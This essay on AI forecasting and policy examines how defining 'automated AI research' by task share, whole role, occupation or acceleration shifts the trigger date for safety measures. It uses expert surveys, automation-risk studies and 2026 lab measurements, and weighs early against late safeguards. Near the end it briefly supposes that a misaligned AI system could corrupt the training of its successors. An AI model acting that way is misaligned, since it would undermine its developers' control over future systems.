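The assumption that AI takes over each task on a particular day is less realistic. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers, who judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from across the economy. They found little sign of AI suddenly mastering a narrow set of tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose gradually from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If research tasks follow the same pattern, AI's progress on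 them is strongly correlated, and the trigger date may depend more on the success rate a company requires than on whether it requires every task. But the study covered only tasks that a language model could attempt, so it provides little evidence about the awkward tasks that AI would take over last.

Length is also a poor guide to when AI would take over some of those awkward tasks. The hypothetical junior researcher's request for computing time takes half an hour, so in the model AI would take it over very early. In practice it could be among the last to be automated, because it depends on colleagues and permissions.

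The hardest tasks are difficult to test even when length is the real obstacle. In June 2026 Anthropic reported METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. If the median task takes eight hours, the last of the 60 tasks takes about 1,000 hours, roughly 60 times the 16 hours in METR's finding.

### All tasks or all occupations

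In expert surveys, the choice of unit can change a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people and, in a separate question, when the same would be true of every occupation. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

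The date for occupations was 77 years later than the date for tasks in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 in 2023, even though an occupation is made up of tasks and its date shouldn't be much later. The gap is much smaller for early dates. In 2023 the researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think harder about obstacles. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would use the machines, although both questions were about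 when automation would be feasible.

This last mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of AI forecasts, describes the occupation question as requiring economic deployment, though the question's wording rules this out. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether the respondents expect people to have AI that does everything better and then leave it unused for generations. Probably few do, and more likely they didn't compare their two answers.

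An earlier survey, run in late 2019 and reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), used wording closer to a task-share definition. It asked when machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" that people can do. The answer was 2060, compared with 2061 and 2060 in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which asked about every task. Adding "almost every" made no visible difference, while changing "tasks" to "occupations" added decades. Either the researchers surveyed expect the last tasks to be automated soon after the rest, or they don't pay much attention to the word "every".

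Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could fully do their own job, AI researcher, moved about 22 years earlier, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 35 years. According to the journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper, this was the only one of the four occupations whose date was earlier than the one given in 2016. Respondents also skipped this question most often. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they chose computing and mathematical jobs more than any other group. They may know better than outsiders how hard their work is to automate, or they may be inclined to think it special.

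A forecast that can move by 22 years in one year is a weak basis for a trigger date. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a later survey from 2024, and its subtitle describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". The organisation's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats the two questions from 2023 as versions of one and merges the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Merging them avoids choosing between two inconsistent dates but hides the disagreement that matters for a threshold.

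Some newer questions combine the two units. For a survey in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median forecast for when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists was 2050. Because the definition covers every such occupation but only a share of the tasks in each, a single occupation that AI can't do well enough could delay the date, even though AI may fall short on up to 10% of the tasks in any occupation.

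People also seem to expect AI to make major discoveries before it can do most of an ordinary job. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only somewhat more than half expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Among the American public, 39% expect AI to be capable of such a discovery, while 5% of workers expect it to be able to do 80% of their jobs.

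### Why 47% became 9%

Survey respondents predicted faster automation when asked about tasks, but in studies of automation risk, judging whole occupations has produced the higher estimates. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2017) judged occupations and estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) judged tasks and put the figure at 9%.

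As Putka and colleagues note, Frey and Osborne judged occupations directly instead of building up from task scores. With help from machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to extend these labels to about 700. They classed an occupation as high risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 70%, and counted everyone in it as being at high risk.

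Arntz and colleagues started from the same ratings, but used a survey of what individual workers do. Two people with the same job title often do different things, and many people in supposedly high-risk occupations spend time on work that is hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face. For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only about a quarter of them could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact.

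The 70% cut-off makes the difference larger. Suppose an occupation with 1,000 workers has a risk rating of 75%. If the occupation is judged as a whole, all 1,000 jobs count as high-risk. If the workers are rated individually, and their ratings range from 45% to 85% with only 200 above 70%, then 200 jobs count as high-risk, even though the average risk may have changed little.

Counting tasks does not always make automation look closer. In both comparisons, the slower answer probably came from the method that drew attention to the leftover work. Survey respondents noticed this work when they had to picture particular jobs, and Arntz and colleagues found it by looking at what each worker did. The two comparisons also measure different things, since the surveys ask when the last task or the last occupation will be automated, while the risk studies estimate how many jobs pass a cut-off.

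A company could make Frey and Osborne's mistake with a whole-role threshold. If its managers think of a junior researcher mainly as someone who writes experiment code, they might declare the role automated as soon as AI can write that code. A whole-role threshold judged by impression could therefore be met before a task-share threshold checked against a list of tasks.

### What the 2026 record would have triggered

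By December 2026, AI had met several possible definitions of automated research but not others. The table uses Anthropic's figures except where it names another organisation.

| 2026 | Measurement | Definitions met | Definitions not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 passes most tests of autonomy, but AI leads less than 1% of the work | Success on short test tasks | Any large share of AI-led work |
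| April | Claude agents design every experiment in a safety project | A closed line of research, if people may choose the problem and the scoring | Replacement of a junior researcher, according to 17 of 18 staff |
| May | AI writes over 80% of approved code | 80% of code | 80% of a researcher's tasks |
| August | AI leads 26% of the work and at least collaborates on over 90% | 25% AI-led, or 90% if collaboration counts | 80% AI-led |
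| September | OpenAI's system does well-defined research tasks under direction | OpenAI's own definition of an intern | The whole of an intern's job |
| November | METR finds that progress has roughly doubled, and Anthropic declares its threshold met | Dramatic acceleration | Substitution for all research staff |

A company that had set its threshold at 80% of code would have acted in May. One that chose 25% AI-led work would have acted by August, and one that relied on acceleration would have acted in November. Under a whole-role definition, the company would still have been waiting in December, so the choice of definition moved the trigger date by at least seven months.

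Waiting until a model can automate the whole role can also give false reassurance. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic argued in February that the risk of its models automating any kind of research and development was very low because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Nine months later, the company declared that its acceleration threshold had been met.

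Forecasters were often surprised too. In July, Kwa guessed that AI would double the pace of research and development once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, and that this could happen "in the next year or so". METR found a rough doubling within four months, though AI may not have caused all of it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress. Only AI company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. A company that sets its trigger by forecast should therefore allow for faster progress than the forecast predicts, though progress over the next 18 months could instead be slower than forecast.

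Anthropic's figures also provide a rough check on the illustrative model. The AI-led share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. On a bell curve, that is about 1.7 standard deviations in five months, or one every three months. In the model, one standard deviation takes twelve months. If AI kept up Anthropic's pace, it would lead 80% of the work around the end of 2026 and the last of 60 tasks in about May 2027. The gap between the definitions would then be a little over four months instead of 18.

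Two measurements can't establish a trend, and this one probably exaggerates the speed. Part of the rise must have come from people handing over work that AI could already do, and that work will eventually run out. Humans also still supervise AI-led tasks. Four months is therefore better treated as a low estimate of the gap.

### When late is worse than early

Whether these gaps matter depends on how long a safeguard takes to build. Suppose the danger begins when AI can do the last of the 60 tasks, 28 months after it can do half of them. A company could start building the safeguard when AI can do 80% of the tasks, in month 10, or when AI meets the whole-role threshold, in month 28.

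| Time needed to build the safeguard | Starting at 80% | Starting at the whole role |
|---|---|---|
| None, such as a pause the company has already prepared | Ready 18 months early | Ready on time |
| 3 months, such as better monitoring | 15 months early | 3 months late |
| 12 months, such as a large security project | 6 months early | 12 months late |
| 24 months, such as a new law and a body to enforce it | 6 months late | 24 months late |

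Let c be the cost of having the safeguard in place for a month before anyone needs it, and h the expected harm from a month without it once the danger has begun. Starting at 80% is better when

c × months early < h × months late.

The early trigger is better for the three-month safeguard if h is more than five times c (15 ÷ 3), and for the twelve-month one if h is more than half of c (6 ÷ 12). If a safeguard takes longer to build than the 18 months between the two dates, the early trigger is better however small h is, because the safeguard would be late even with the early trigger.

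Many of the important safeguards are in that last group. Chan and colleagues warn that setting up new laws, institutions and physical defences can take years, so starting only once the dangerous capabilities appear will be too late. Neither 80% nor 100% is a sensible point to start work on these safeguards.

The case for waiting is even weaker if the danger begins earlier. If it begins at 90%, in month 15, a company that waits until the whole role is automated is 13 months late, even with a safeguard it can switch on immediately.

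The harm from a late trigger date could also grow quickly. If progress ran ten times faster after full automation, as Chan and colleagues calculate, a security project that finished twelve months late would be about ten years of progress behind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot study of a milder acceleration, in which six years of progress take two. Forecasters gave this an 18% chance if AI first outperformed people on month-long research projects. According to the report, such uncertainty creates "extreme planning challenges" for governments.

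Experts disagree about h, which explains part of their disagreement about thresholds. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They disagreed about when it would happen, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at AI companies were. Someone who considers explosive growth very unlikely could reasonably prefer a later trigger for an expensive safeguard.

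Acting too early has drawbacks. A pause delays any benefits from the AI, which Chan and colleagues think could include medical cures years or decades sooner. They also warn that a government with the power to slow research could abuse it by holding back every company except one it favours. A company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor.

A company can usually correct an early trigger by lifting the pause or relaxing the rule, but it can't recover a stolen model, and it may not be able to undo the damage if a misaligned system has corrupted the training of its successors. A late trigger is therefore worse when the harm is hard to reverse and the safeguard is slow to build or causes little disruption if adopted early. An early trigger is worse when the safeguard is disruptive, the company can start it at once, and the danger arises only once the last task is automated.

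The speed of progress can matter more than any of this. In the illustrative model, a company that wants to finish a twelve-month project by the time AI can do all 60 tasks should start when AI can do about 91% of them. If progress instead matched the pace of Anthropic's figures from March to August, the company should start at about 4%, a level Anthropic passed in roughly May 2026.
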